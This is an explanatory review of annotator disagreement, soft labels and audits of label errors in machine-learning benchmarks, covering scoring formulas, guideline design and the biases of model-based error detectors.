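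Guo and colleagues also used the model to revise the English clips' labels, which came from an older dataset, and changed 1,031 of them. Their manual audit of the English clips found that some of the changes corrected plain errors, such as conflicting labels on duplicate clips. These errors are easy to verify because two different labels for the same clip can't both be right. Most of the disputed Chinese clips lack this kind of evidence, so their scores depend on the model's assumptions until someone checks a sample.

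## The case for keeping disagreement in the dataset

Many researchers reject the Dawid-Skene model's assumption that every item has one true label. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that when careful people disagree about an item, it often has several defensible labels, and that publishing only one of them misstates the facts.

Their examples come from medical texts in which crowdworkers named the relation between two highlighted terms. One sentence reported that patients given gadolinium agents showed signs of a particular disease. Some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect". The label scheme treated these as separate relations, but most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed. All the workers agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed "treats". They disagreed about another, which said that people used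 DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. This sentence only implies that antibiotics treat typhus. If the gold label is "treats" for both sentences, a system loses as much for missing the implied relation as for missing the stated one.

Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) point out in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* that machine translation has long accepted several correct answers, with scoring methods that allow for more than one reference translation. They want the same for labelling tasks, because "in many cases, more than one answer is correct". They also oppose evaluating systems only on items with high agreement, as Guo and colleagues did for their main results on EmoS, because this hides how hard the task is.

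This position is known as perspectivism. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Weak perspectivism gathers many people's labels but may still merge them into one, while strong perspectivism keeps them all through training and scoring. More recently, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and called the usual practice of using single labels a "consensus trap".

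Cabitza and colleagues extend the argument to medicine, where one might expect a single truth. In a study they cite, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images with an inter-rater agreement (alpha) of 0.76, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the majority label represented the experts poorly. But the radiologists may instead have each made different mistakes on at least 11% of the images. The majority would then be more accurate than any of them, as supporters of the Dawid-Skene model would expect. The labels alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

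### Ambiguity, differences between people, and error

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for "plausible variation in annotation". She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that the different views cannot all be right. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention.

Basile and colleagues trace differences between labels to the item, the annotator and the context. A smile in a film clip may be ambiguous enough that "joy" and "surprise" both fit. Two viewers who understand a clip in the same way may still disagree, because of their backgrounds or values, over whether a sarcastic remark counts as anger. The same viewer may also answer differently on another day or click the wrong button.

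An ambiguous clip, a difference in values and a wrong click could each produce two votes for one label and one for another, but a benchmark's builders would want to treat them differently. If the clip is ambiguous, a system should get credit for either label, while a wrong click should not count at all. When people differ in their values, the right answer depends on whose judgment the system is supposed to predict.

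The type of task gives some indication of the likely cause of disagreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale. Tasks at one end, such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, concern observable facts, so a differing answer is almost certainly a mistake. Tasks in the middle, such as naming the object in a photograph, can be defined well by guidelines but include some ambiguous items. Tasks at the other end, such as identifying sexist language, draw on people's own beliefs. Kraus and Kroll would preserve disagreement in the last two groups, but they reject the view that every label in a subjective task is equally valid, because all labelling contains some error.

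### Guidelines that invite judgment and guidelines that prescribe it

Dataset builders can influence how much their annotators disagree through the guidelines they write. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, which ask annotators for their own judgment, from prescriptive ones, which ask them to apply a single view that the guidelines spell out. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive guidelines, while a social media company that wants a system to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

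To compare descriptive and prescriptive annotation, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition, but no detailed guidelines.

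| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines accounted for nearly all the difference in agreement. Annotators in the control group agreed with one another no more than those in the descriptive group did, and the posts that divided annotators did not differ systematically between the two groups. A project that asks whether a post "is hate speech" and adds a one-line definition is therefore probably collecting personal opinions, even if it later treats them as applications of a standard. Röttger and colleagues think that many existing datasets neither survey opinions properly nor apply one view consistently.

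The higher kappa does not show that the prescriptive labels are more valid. Aroyo and Welty complain that detailed rules can force annotators into choices they don't believe. In one project, annotators had to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving "the nation's capital" as placing her there. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who pursued high agreement on violence in television programmes and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

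These examples count against prescriptive guidelines when a dataset is supposed to reflect ordinary understanding. They matter less for a content policy, where the labels only have to follow the rules and anyone who dislikes the rules can read and challenge them. A kappa of 0.20 is a sign that the guidelines or the annotators need attention if the guidelines are prescriptive, but if they are descriptive it can at best show how subjective the task is, as Röttger and colleagues argue. A descriptive project therefore can't use kappa as its usual check on quality and has to find another.

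### Soft labels and their scores

The usual way to preserve disagreement is to publish soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each label. These shares add up to 1 in a single-label task but can add up to more in a multi-label task, because one annotator can choose several labels.

A system that outputs probabilities can then be compared with the shares directly. Let pₖ be the share of annotators who chose label k and qₖ the system's probability for it. Three common scores for a single-label item are:

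soft accuracy = ∑ₖ min(pₖ, qₖ)

cross-entropy = −∑ₖ pₖ × ln qₖ

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ ∑ₖ pₖ × log₂(pₖ ÷ mₖ) + ½ ∑ₖ qₖ × log₂(qₖ ÷ mₖ)

where mₖ is the midpoint between pₖ and qₖ. Soft accuracy is the part of the annotators' distribution that the system predicted correctly. Cross-entropy penalises a system heavily for giving a low probability to a label that many people chose. Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common, so researchers often subtract it from 1 to make higher scores better.

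Suppose six of ten annotators say a clip is sad and four say it is not. The table shows three systems' scores on this clip.

| Probability of "sad" | Matches the majority? | Soft accuracy | 1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1.23 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Under a majority-vote gold label, the second system would count as right and the third as wrong, although the third is much closer to what the annotators said. All three soft scores rank the third system above the second.

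Cross-entropy is hard to interpret because even a perfect prediction does not score zero when annotators disagree. On a clip that splits annotators evenly, a system that predicts the split exactly scores 0.69. A system that predicts 50% on a clip where everyone agrees also scores 0.69, although its prediction is uninformative. The score can rank systems on the same dataset, but a dataset with more disagreement will produce higher scores even if the systems are equally good.

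Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, introduced soft accuracy to language tasks, borrowing it from satellite imaging, where one patch of a picture can be part land and part water. They prefer it to Jensen-Shannon divergence partly because the divergence can make poor predictions look good. If annotators split evenly between two labels and a model predicts 20% and 80%, soft accuracy is 0.70, while 1 minus the divergence is 0.93. Soft accuracy also matched people's preferences better than the other scores, but the correlation was modest, so there isn't a strong case for making any of them the standard.

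### Does training on soft labels help?

Kurniawan and colleagues also compared 14 training methods on six datasets with six scores. Two simple methods generally did best: training on soft labels, and treating each annotator's label as a separate training example. Both beat more elaborate methods that trained systems directly on the new soft scores.

Öhman and Koufakou (2026) found more of a trade-off in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*. Three annotators labelled 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, choosing up to three of eight emotions for each. Öhman and Koufakou then trained a language model, BERT, on three versions of the labels. The hard labels included every emotion that at least one annotator had chosen. The soft labels were vote shares, and the third version weighted those shares by how intense the annotators thought the emotion was.

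| Training labels | F1, averaged over emotions | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.616 | 0.681 |
| Soft | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Soft, weighted by intensity | 0.607 | 0.548 |

Hard labels gave the best F1, which scores yes-or-no answers, but soft labels gave probabilities closer to the spread of human judgments, as measured by cross-entropy. The difference in F1 is small and comes from a single training run. The difference in cross-entropy is larger, and it persisted when Öhman and Koufakou left out the annotator who had labelled the fewest passages. Without that annotator, cross-entropy was 0.564 for plain soft labels and 0.717 for hard labels. Weighting the soft labels by intensity no longer helped, giving a cross-entropy of 0.578.

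A simple baseline makes the soft-label result less impressive. The two most active annotators chose about two of the eight emotions for each passage they labelled, so the average vote share was roughly 26%. A model that ignored the text and gave every emotion a probability of 26% would have a cross-entropy of about 0.57, about the same as the model trained on plain soft labels. The soft-label model may therefore have learned how often annotators choose an emotion without learning which passages divide them. Hard labels would have taught a model to overestimate that frequency, since they count an emotion as present even if only one annotator chose it.

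### Comparing a model with individual annotators

Soft labels still merge the annotators' labels into one record per item. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) keeps each annotator's labels separate. Its test is meant to establish whether a language model can replace human annotators, and it requires at least three people and between 50 and 100 items.

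The test leaves out one annotator at a time. When annotator A is left out, the researchers count, for each item, how many of the remaining annotators agree with A and how many agree with the model. The model gets a point if its count is at least as high as A's, and A gets a point if A's count is at least as high as the model's, so both get a point for a tie. The model wins against A if a statistical test shows that its share of points is higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the greater cost of human work. The researchers repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

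For example, suppose that on 100 clips the model is closer to the other annotators 15 times, A is closer 20 times, and they tie 65 times. Counting ties for both, the model scores 80% and A scores 85%. With an allowance of 0.1, the model does not win, because a true gap of ten points would produce an observed gap this small about one time in five (p ≈ 0.20). With an allowance of 0.2, it wins (p ≈ 0.006). The result therefore depends on how much accuracy the researchers will give up for the savings, so a reader needs to know which allowance they chose.

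Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, since replaced by much stronger ones, passed on eight. The test takes each person's labels into account but does not reward variety, so a model can pass without reproducing human disagreement. Because the most popular answer is the most likely to match the remaining annotators, a model that always gives it will do well, and one that faithfully imitates a dissenter will do badly.

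### Are three annotators enough?

One objection to soft labels is that most datasets have too few annotators to support them. With three annotators, a label's vote share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If two of three randomly chosen viewers see joy in a clip, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all viewers who would runs from 9% to 99%.

Aroyo and Welty's reply is to recruit more annotators. In their experiments, the distribution of labels stabilised at 15 to 20 annotators per sentence. But the results they show combine labels from 30 sentences, and a single item needs more annotators. If 13 of 20 annotators see joy in an item, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all annotators who would see it is still 41% to 85%. Röttger and colleagues think that a representative distribution for each item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. They mention a study that used 641 annotators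 but covered only 15 posts.

There is a better reply for benchmarks, where the score averages over many items. Cross-entropy changes linearly with the vote share, so random errors in the shares cancel out over a large dataset, even with three annotators per item. Soft accuracy lacks this property. If 90% of people would answer "yes" to every item and three randomly chosen annotators label each one, a system that predicts 90% would average a soft accuracy of 0.85, while an overconfident one that predicts 98% would average 0.89. Cross-entropy, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, at 0.33 and 0.41. A dataset with few annotators can therefore support a sound comparison between systems if it uses a suitable score and nobody relies on the shares for individual items.

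### Can anyone separate careless labels from minority views?

Adding annotators does not help if some of them are careless, because careless answers count toward the vote shares like any others. Plank lists distinguishing errors from real variation as one of the field's open problems. A soft label may also partly reflect the inconsistency within individual annotators that Abercrombie and colleagues measured.

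In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found that common filters for poor annotators often remove the wrong people. They used two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers through quality checks. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 items, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were spammers. The researchers ranked the annotators by three measures, then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked people. The measures were competence as estimated by the MACE model, average Cohen's kappa with other annotators, and a quality score from Aroyo and Welty's CrowdTruth framework.

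On the safety data, MACE and kappa identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody, as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. On the survey data, no filter did better than removing nobody. Once about 5% of annotators had been removed, every method moved the average answers further from those of the genuine annotators. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest, although it is meant to preserve informative disagreement.

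The filters failed because they look for unusual answers. Most spammers' answers were indistinguishable from everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always picks the most popular answer agrees with other people fairly often, unlike a sincere dissenter. The 5% limit comes from only two datasets, so it is not a general rule, but the reason for the failure probably applies to other subjective tasks.

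Evidence from outside the labels, such as attention checks or the time spent on each item, is safer. Öhman and Koufakou had such evidence for the second of their three annotators, who labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages. They attributed this to low engagement, partly because the same person had left other research tasks similarly incomplete. Even so, removing this annotator lowered the hard-label model's F1 from 0.616 to 0.606.

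### Whose views count?

A vote share describes the people who voted, so someone has to decide whom to recruit. Röttger and colleagues cite research showing that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The soft label for a post in that dialect would therefore depend on who labelled it.

Perspectivists answer that a single gold label involves the same choice but hides it. Cabitza and colleagues want developers to ask, "whose opinion is the model relying on in its prediction?" This is a fair objection to majority voting, but a soft label is not necessarily representative either. The three people who labelled Hemingway's novel were women in their mid-twenties from one research group, so their vote shares don't show how readers in general would respond.

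The purpose of the dataset has to determine whose judgments count. Kraus and Kroll recommend asking the people who will use the system, and Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. For a content policy, the builders may decide that labels should reflect only the policy, and then it is more honest to give annotators prescriptive guidelines than to survey their opinions. Where several groups matter, averaging their labels can hide the main finding. If half of the annotators call a post hateful, they may all be torn about it, or one group may be unanimous that it is hateful and another that it is not.

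### Different records with the same vote shares

Averages hide other differences too. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) gives an example in which three annotators label a passage for fear and anticipation.

| What happened | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Share for fear | Share for anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person saw both emotions | fear, anticipation | fear | no emotion | 2/3 | 1/3 |
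| Two readings compete | fear | fear | anticipation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| One answer is missing | fear, anticipation | fear | blank | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the first record, the annotator who chose anticipation also chose fear, while in the second, the annotator who chose anticipation did not choose fear. In the third, annotator 3 may never have read the passage, and the shares match those of the other records only because the calculation treats the blank as "no emotion". Without the blank, the shares are 1 for fear and 1/2 for anticipation. Majority voting doesn't distinguish the three records either, since it returns "fear" for each.

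The difference would matter to anyone testing whether a system can recognise mixed feelings, because only the first record gives any evidence that the passage contains them. It also matters for explaining the disagreement, since a vote share does not show whether an extra label came from the passage or from one annotator's habit of giving many labels.

Öhman and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each annotator's original labels, with an anonymous identifier that stays the same across items and separate codes for "no emotion" and for a missing answer. This answers the objection about identical vote shares and partly answers the others. With the individual labels, users can look for careless annotators, compare groups, run the alternative annotator test or fit a Dawid-Skene model, none of which they can do with soft labels alone.

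## The case for checking gold labels against evidence

BIRD is a benchmark for systems that turn questions into database queries. One of its questions asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The gold query counts pupils in "K-12", and a note supplied with the question defines grades 1 through 12 as K-12. But K-12 includes kindergarten, so the gold query answers a different question. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found the same mistake in two more of BIRD's questions.

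Extra annotators would probably not have exposed the error, because they would all have read the same note and agreed. The Dawid-Skene model would then have given their answer a probability close to 1. Looking up "K-12" settles the question in a minute. Statistics calculated from the labels can't replace looking at an item again when someone can check its answer.

Even carefully produced gold labels need to be checked against evidence. BIRD's creators used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, but Jin and Zhu still found faults in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a widely used subset.

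### How an audit works

Auditors can estimate a dataset's error rate by checking a random sample of its items. Jin and Zhu randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set and had to correct 48, which gives an estimated error rate of about 38% to 58% for the whole set.

Auditors can also check only suspicious items, which finds more errors per hour but doesn't give an error rate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently. Three experts had vetted each problem in 2024. In the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one problem, the tests that decide whether a solution is correct required a function called "get_annotation", a name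 the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

People then label the chosen items again, ideally without seeing the original label or any model's answer. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) did this with datasets that ask whether one text is consistent with another. Two of the researchers judged the items separately, in shuffled order, and then discussed their differences. Jin and Zhu's experts instead read reports from an AI agent that had already tested each gold query. This is less risky for database queries than for matters of opinion, because the experts could run their own queries. They rejected about one in six of the errors the agent reported in Mini-Dev.

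Auditors also have to separate wrong labels from ambiguous items. One BIRD question asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", but two tables have a diagnosis column. Jin and Zhu count such questions as errors. Ambiguity affected 78 of the 263 faulty questions in Mini-Dev, so at least 185 questions (37% of Mini-Dev) had some other fault.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) counted wrong formulas and ambiguous sentences separately in two datasets of English sentences translated into logical formulas. In a sample of 100 items from MALLS, 42 formulas were wrong and 51 sentences were ambiguous, with 19 items having both problems. For the other 32 ambiguous sentences, the published formula was defensible, but so was at least one other. A system that gives another defensible formula loses a point without making a mistake. Supporters of keeping disagreement would treat these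 items as information about the language rather than as faults.

Next, the auditors correct or remove the bad items. A correction can involve more than the label. Jin and Zhu changed 41 gold queries, rewrote 19 questions and added records to the database in six cases. One gold query was supposed to find the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, but it sorted lap times as text, which ranks an 11-minute lap as faster than a two-minute one. The database contained no lap that would reveal the problem, so Jin and Zhu added one.

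The final step is to score the same models on the old and the corrected versions.

### What recent audits have found

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues showed that label errors were common in widely used test sets and could affect how models rank. Many of the newest audits examine language model benchmarks.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, examined the test split of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired AI responses in which a person marked the better one. They had a language model predict each recorded preference, first without an example and then after seeing a similar labelled conversation. They flagged the 450 pairs for which these examples had the most unusual effect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar conversation that most contradicted it, and judged whether either label was reversed.

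| Benchmark and audit | Items checked | Errors | Effect of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD development set (Jin and Zhu) | 100, at random | 48%, including ambiguous questions | 16 systems changed by −7% to +31% and by up to nine places |
| Spider 2.0-Snow, also database queries (Jin and Zhu) | All 121 with public answers | 62.8%, including ambiguous questions | Not rescored |
| FOLIO validation split (Brunello and colleagues) | 275 | 42.5% | Three models gained 11 to 23 points |
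| MALLS test set (Brunello and colleagues) | The first 100 | 42% | Three models gained 16 to 20 points |
| HH-RLHF test split (Song and colleagues) | 450 flagged pairs out of 8,552 | 191 wrong labels, according to Gemini | One model gained 0.7 points |
| Four text-consistency datasets (Nahum and colleagues) | 160 from each, at random | 6.2% to 21.2% | Nine models moved by up to six places |

Error rates are highest for queries and formulas, which have more parts that can go wrong than a yes-or-no label does. If an annotator gets each of ten parts right 95% of the time, the whole answer is right only about 60% of the time.

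Well-known benchmarks have similar problems. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a standard multi-subject exam for language models, contain errors. The Jais team audited 15 Arabic benchmark sets and removed 5.3% of the items overall, with rates for individual sets ranging from 0.6% to 18.2%. Translation is one source of error. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examines an Icelandic reading test in which the correct answer to one question was the country Turkey, but the translation named the bird.

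Early estimates of error rates can be far too low, as TACRED's was. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, from undergraduate to research level, that experts wrote and reviewed. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released that June corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together these are 42% of the original 350.

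### How label errors move a score

Suppose that a task has two classes, a system is right on a share *a* of the items, and a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong. The system gets a point if it and the label are both right, or if both are wrong, because with two classes two wrong answers must match. If the system's errors are independent of the label errors, the first case has probability *a*(1 − *e*) and the second (1 − *a*)*e*, so

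measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If a system is 95% accurate but 5% of the labels it is scored against are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Its apparent error rate is 9.5%, nearly double the true rate of 5%.

The formula can also be written as *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*. With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, and the gap between any two systems shrinks by a tenth. The better system still has the higher expected score as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If answers are open-ended, so that a wrong answer almost never matches a wrong label, the score is *a*(1 − *e*), or 90.25% in the example.

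Independent errors are thus a fairly mild problem, but the formula fails when systems and labels make the same mistakes. Let *s* be the share of items on which the system and the label are both wrong. In a two-class task,

measured accuracy = *a* − *e* + 2*s*

In this invented comparison, 5% of the labels are wrong:

| | True accuracy | Items where system and label are both wrong | Measured accuracy |
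|---|---|---|---|
| System X, independent errors | 95% | 0.25% | 90.5% |
| System Y, shared errors | 92% | 3% | 93% |

Y is worse than X but scores 2.5 points higher. Correcting the labels would raise X's score and lower Y's. In general, correcting labels raises the score of a system that was right on more than half of the mislabelled items.

Systems can make the same errors as the labels because they learned from data with the same faults, because the same cue misleads people and machines, or because they have memorised the answers. OpenAI found evidence of memorisation in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible as written. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

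The FOLIO results don't fit the independence assumption either. Scored against the corrected formulas, Gemma 4 translated 74.2% of the items correctly and Qwen3 58.5%. With 42.5% of the original formulas wrong, the open-ended version of the equation predicts original scores of about 43% and 34%. The actual scores were 50.9% and 47.5%. The items with faulty formulas may have been harder, or the models may have reproduced some of the faults, which was easier because the list of symbols they had to use came from the original formulas.

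### Do corrections change rankings?

The 16 systems' rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 BIRD questions had a rank correlation of only 0.32. Contextual-SQL fell from first place to seventh. CHESS rose from seventh to a tie for first, and its accuracy went from 62% to 81%.

Some of this comes from the systems being given clearer questions the second time, rather than from wrong labels. CHESS gained points on 26 questions. On 12 of them, Jin and Zhu had changed only the gold query, most often by adding an instruction to count each record once. On the other 14, they had also changed the question or its background note. SFT CodeS-15B, which had the largest fall, gained six points and lost three where only the gold query changed. Two of those losses came on questions where it had made the same mistake as the annotators. Where the question or note also changed, it gained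 three points and lost ten. Corrected gold queries alone would have raised its score from 56% to 59%, but it ended at 52%. A ranking based only on the questions with unchanged wording would better show how much the label errors mattered.

Nahum and colleagues kept the same items and changed only the labels. GPT-4 rose from third to first among nine models, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on these datasets, dropped from second to eighth. One plausible reason is that DeBERTa-v3 had learned the mistakes in the original labels.

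Correcting a benchmark's labels can also leave model rankings mostly unchanged. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.90 between the original and corrected rankings, which means that about 95% of pairs of models kept their order. One model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but it gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong and lost credit for 13% of those originally marked right. These changes affected nearly 18% of the images and almost cancelled out. A stable score is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct, and studying a model's individual failures on such a benchmark will give a false picture of many of them.

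Small rates of label error matter most when the leading systems have similar scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) makes this point about choosing a word's meaning in context, a task where the best systems score within a point of each other and a few percent of wrong labels can decide their ranking.

### Detecting errors with item response theory

Rereading every item takes a lot of work, so researchers look for ways to find the suspicious ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, adapted a method from educational testing, where a question that the best students keep missing and weaker students get right is a reason to check the answer key.

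Item response theory estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's characteristics together. In the version Land and Bikel use, the probability that a model with ability θ matches an item's gold label is

*c* + (*d* − *c*) ÷ (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *k* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The value *c* is the probability of a match for a very weak model, and *d* is the probability for a very strong one. A sound item has a *d* close to 1, even if it is hard. If the label is wrong, *d* is low, because stronger models increasingly choose a different answer.

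Estimating *d* directly was unreliable. One mislabelled item got a *d* of 0.73, which hardly looks suspicious. Land and Bikel therefore fit two curves to each item, one with *d* fixed at 1 and one with *d* fixed at 0, and compare how well they fit the models' answers. Their score is the average log-likelihood per model with *d* = 0 minus the average with *d* = 1. A positive score means the answers look more like those for a mislabelled item.

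In a simplified example, ten models answer an item. Four of the five weaker models match the gold label, but only one of the five stronger ones does. A curve that can't fall as ability rises fits best when it gives every model a 0.5 probability of matching, for an average log-likelihood of ln 0.5 = −0.69. A curve that falls from 0.8 for the weaker models to 0.2 for the stronger ones averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The score is the difference, 0.19, so the method flags the item.

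Land and Bikel applied the method to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. It flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or too subjective to have one right answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Of the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% were mislabelled. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label did nearly as well, at 91.5%, so most of the information comes from the strong models' disagreement.

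Some of the errors came from older datasets, because benchmark builders often reuse existing items. Mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, turned up unchanged in later benchmarks, so correcting only GSM8K would leave the copies wrong.

In the same data, a reward model called Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B benefited from wrong labels. (A reward model scores AI responses, usually to train another model.) On the preference benchmarks, it agreed with the detected mislabels 78% of the time, while similar models did so 38% of the time. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, that difference would raise the model's score by two percentage points. Land and Bikel suspect either that its very large training set overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them.

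The 81% and 3% figures need some caution because no person checked most of the items. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models, which is likely to favour a detector that is itself based on strong models' disagreement with the label. Even on these figures, the detector missed around four in ten bad items, since about 700 of the flagged items were bad and so were about 550 (3%) of the roughly 18,000 unflagged ones.

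### Do model-based detectors favour models?

Any detector that relies on models' answers will miss a wrong label when the models make the same mistake. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measured this problem by comparing model judges with a human annotator. The judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that the annotator found in ImageNet-Hard, and almost all of those found in ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs.

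The blind spot also skews the corrected scores. Nahum and colleagues had four language models label every item as consistent or inconsistent, then combined their answers. Experts decided the label only where the combined answer differed from the original label. Because there were only two possible labels, any label the experts changed became the models' answer, so the corrections could not lower the combined models' accuracy. The other 458 items kept their original labels, even if the label and the combined answer were both wrong. Two of the four models, GPT-4 and PaLM2, were among those that rose most in the new ranking.

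This doesn't make the corrections wrong. The experts worked without seeing the models' answers and, judging by the figures, agreed with the original label on slightly more than half of the disputed items. But the rise in the language models' scores and the fall in DeBERTa-v3's are probably both too large, because nobody looked for the errors whose correction would have had the opposite effect. Relabelling 100 of the 458 items, chosen at random, would have shown roughly how many such errors there were.

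The Jais audit has a stronger bias in the same direction. It considered only items that at least one strong model had got wrong, and the three frontier models that reviewed them could see the gold answer. A model that scored 80% and had missed every removed item would now score 84.5% without getting any more answers right.

Models can also introduce labels that no person has checked. Brunello and colleagues propose a procedure in which a language model judges and rewrites formulas, and people review the most doubtful items. They report that FOLIO reaches 90% accuracy after people review fewer than 20% of the items, whereas people reviewing in no particular order would have to check over 76% to reach the same accuracy. FOLIO starts at 57.5%, so correcting a fifth of the items by hand can raise its accuracy to at most 77.5%. The rest of the improvement must come from formulas that the model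 rewrote and nobody reviewed. That may be acceptable for training data, but a benchmark built this way would partly measure how closely systems resemble the model that repaired it.

Detectors are therefore good for deciding which items people should check first. To estimate how many errors remain, auditors also need people to label a random sample of the items the detector did not flag, without seeing any model's answer.

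### Auditors have standards of their own

People who check gold labels also disagree with each other. Brunello and colleagues' two reviewers, both trained in logic, differed over whether a formula was correct on 9.1% of FOLIO and 7% of MALLS, and over whether a sentence was ambiguous on 10.2% of FOLIO and 13% of MALLS. Nahum and colleagues' two experts reviewed mostly disputed items. Their kappa was 0.49 when they judged independently and 0.85 after they discussed their differences.

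Some of the disagreement is about strictness. Ingimundarson and colleagues had three linguists rate samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks as valid, flawed or severely flawed, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.22 to 0.74. Agreement was lowest on a machine-translated benchmark in which none of them found a valid item, so they disagreed only about how bad the items were. The low alpha hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use that benchmark, but it would matter a great deal for a published rate of "severe" errors.

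The number of label errors found in a dataset can vary several times over depending on how strict the reviewer is. Song and colleagues had models from two other companies repeat Gemini's review of HH-RLHF. Of the 191 errors Gemini reported, at least one other model confirmed 118 and both confirmed 38. The three models differed mainly in how much evidence they required before marking a label wrong. Gemini also marked the label wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 31.5% of flagged ones. At the 18.4% rate, the whole test split would contain more than 1,500 errors, which suggests that many of these labels reflected a difference in preference rather than an annotator's mistake.

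Even database queries leave some room for judgment. Nine of the Mini-Dev questions that Jin and Zhu fault involve patients' ages. The notes supplied with the questions define age as the current year minus the year of birth, whereas Jin and Zhu follow the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in counting only completed years. Their method is the correct one, but a system that followed the notes did what the benchmark asked, and a more lenient auditor might not have faulted those questions. An earlier team of experts had found errors in 32.3% of Mini-Dev.

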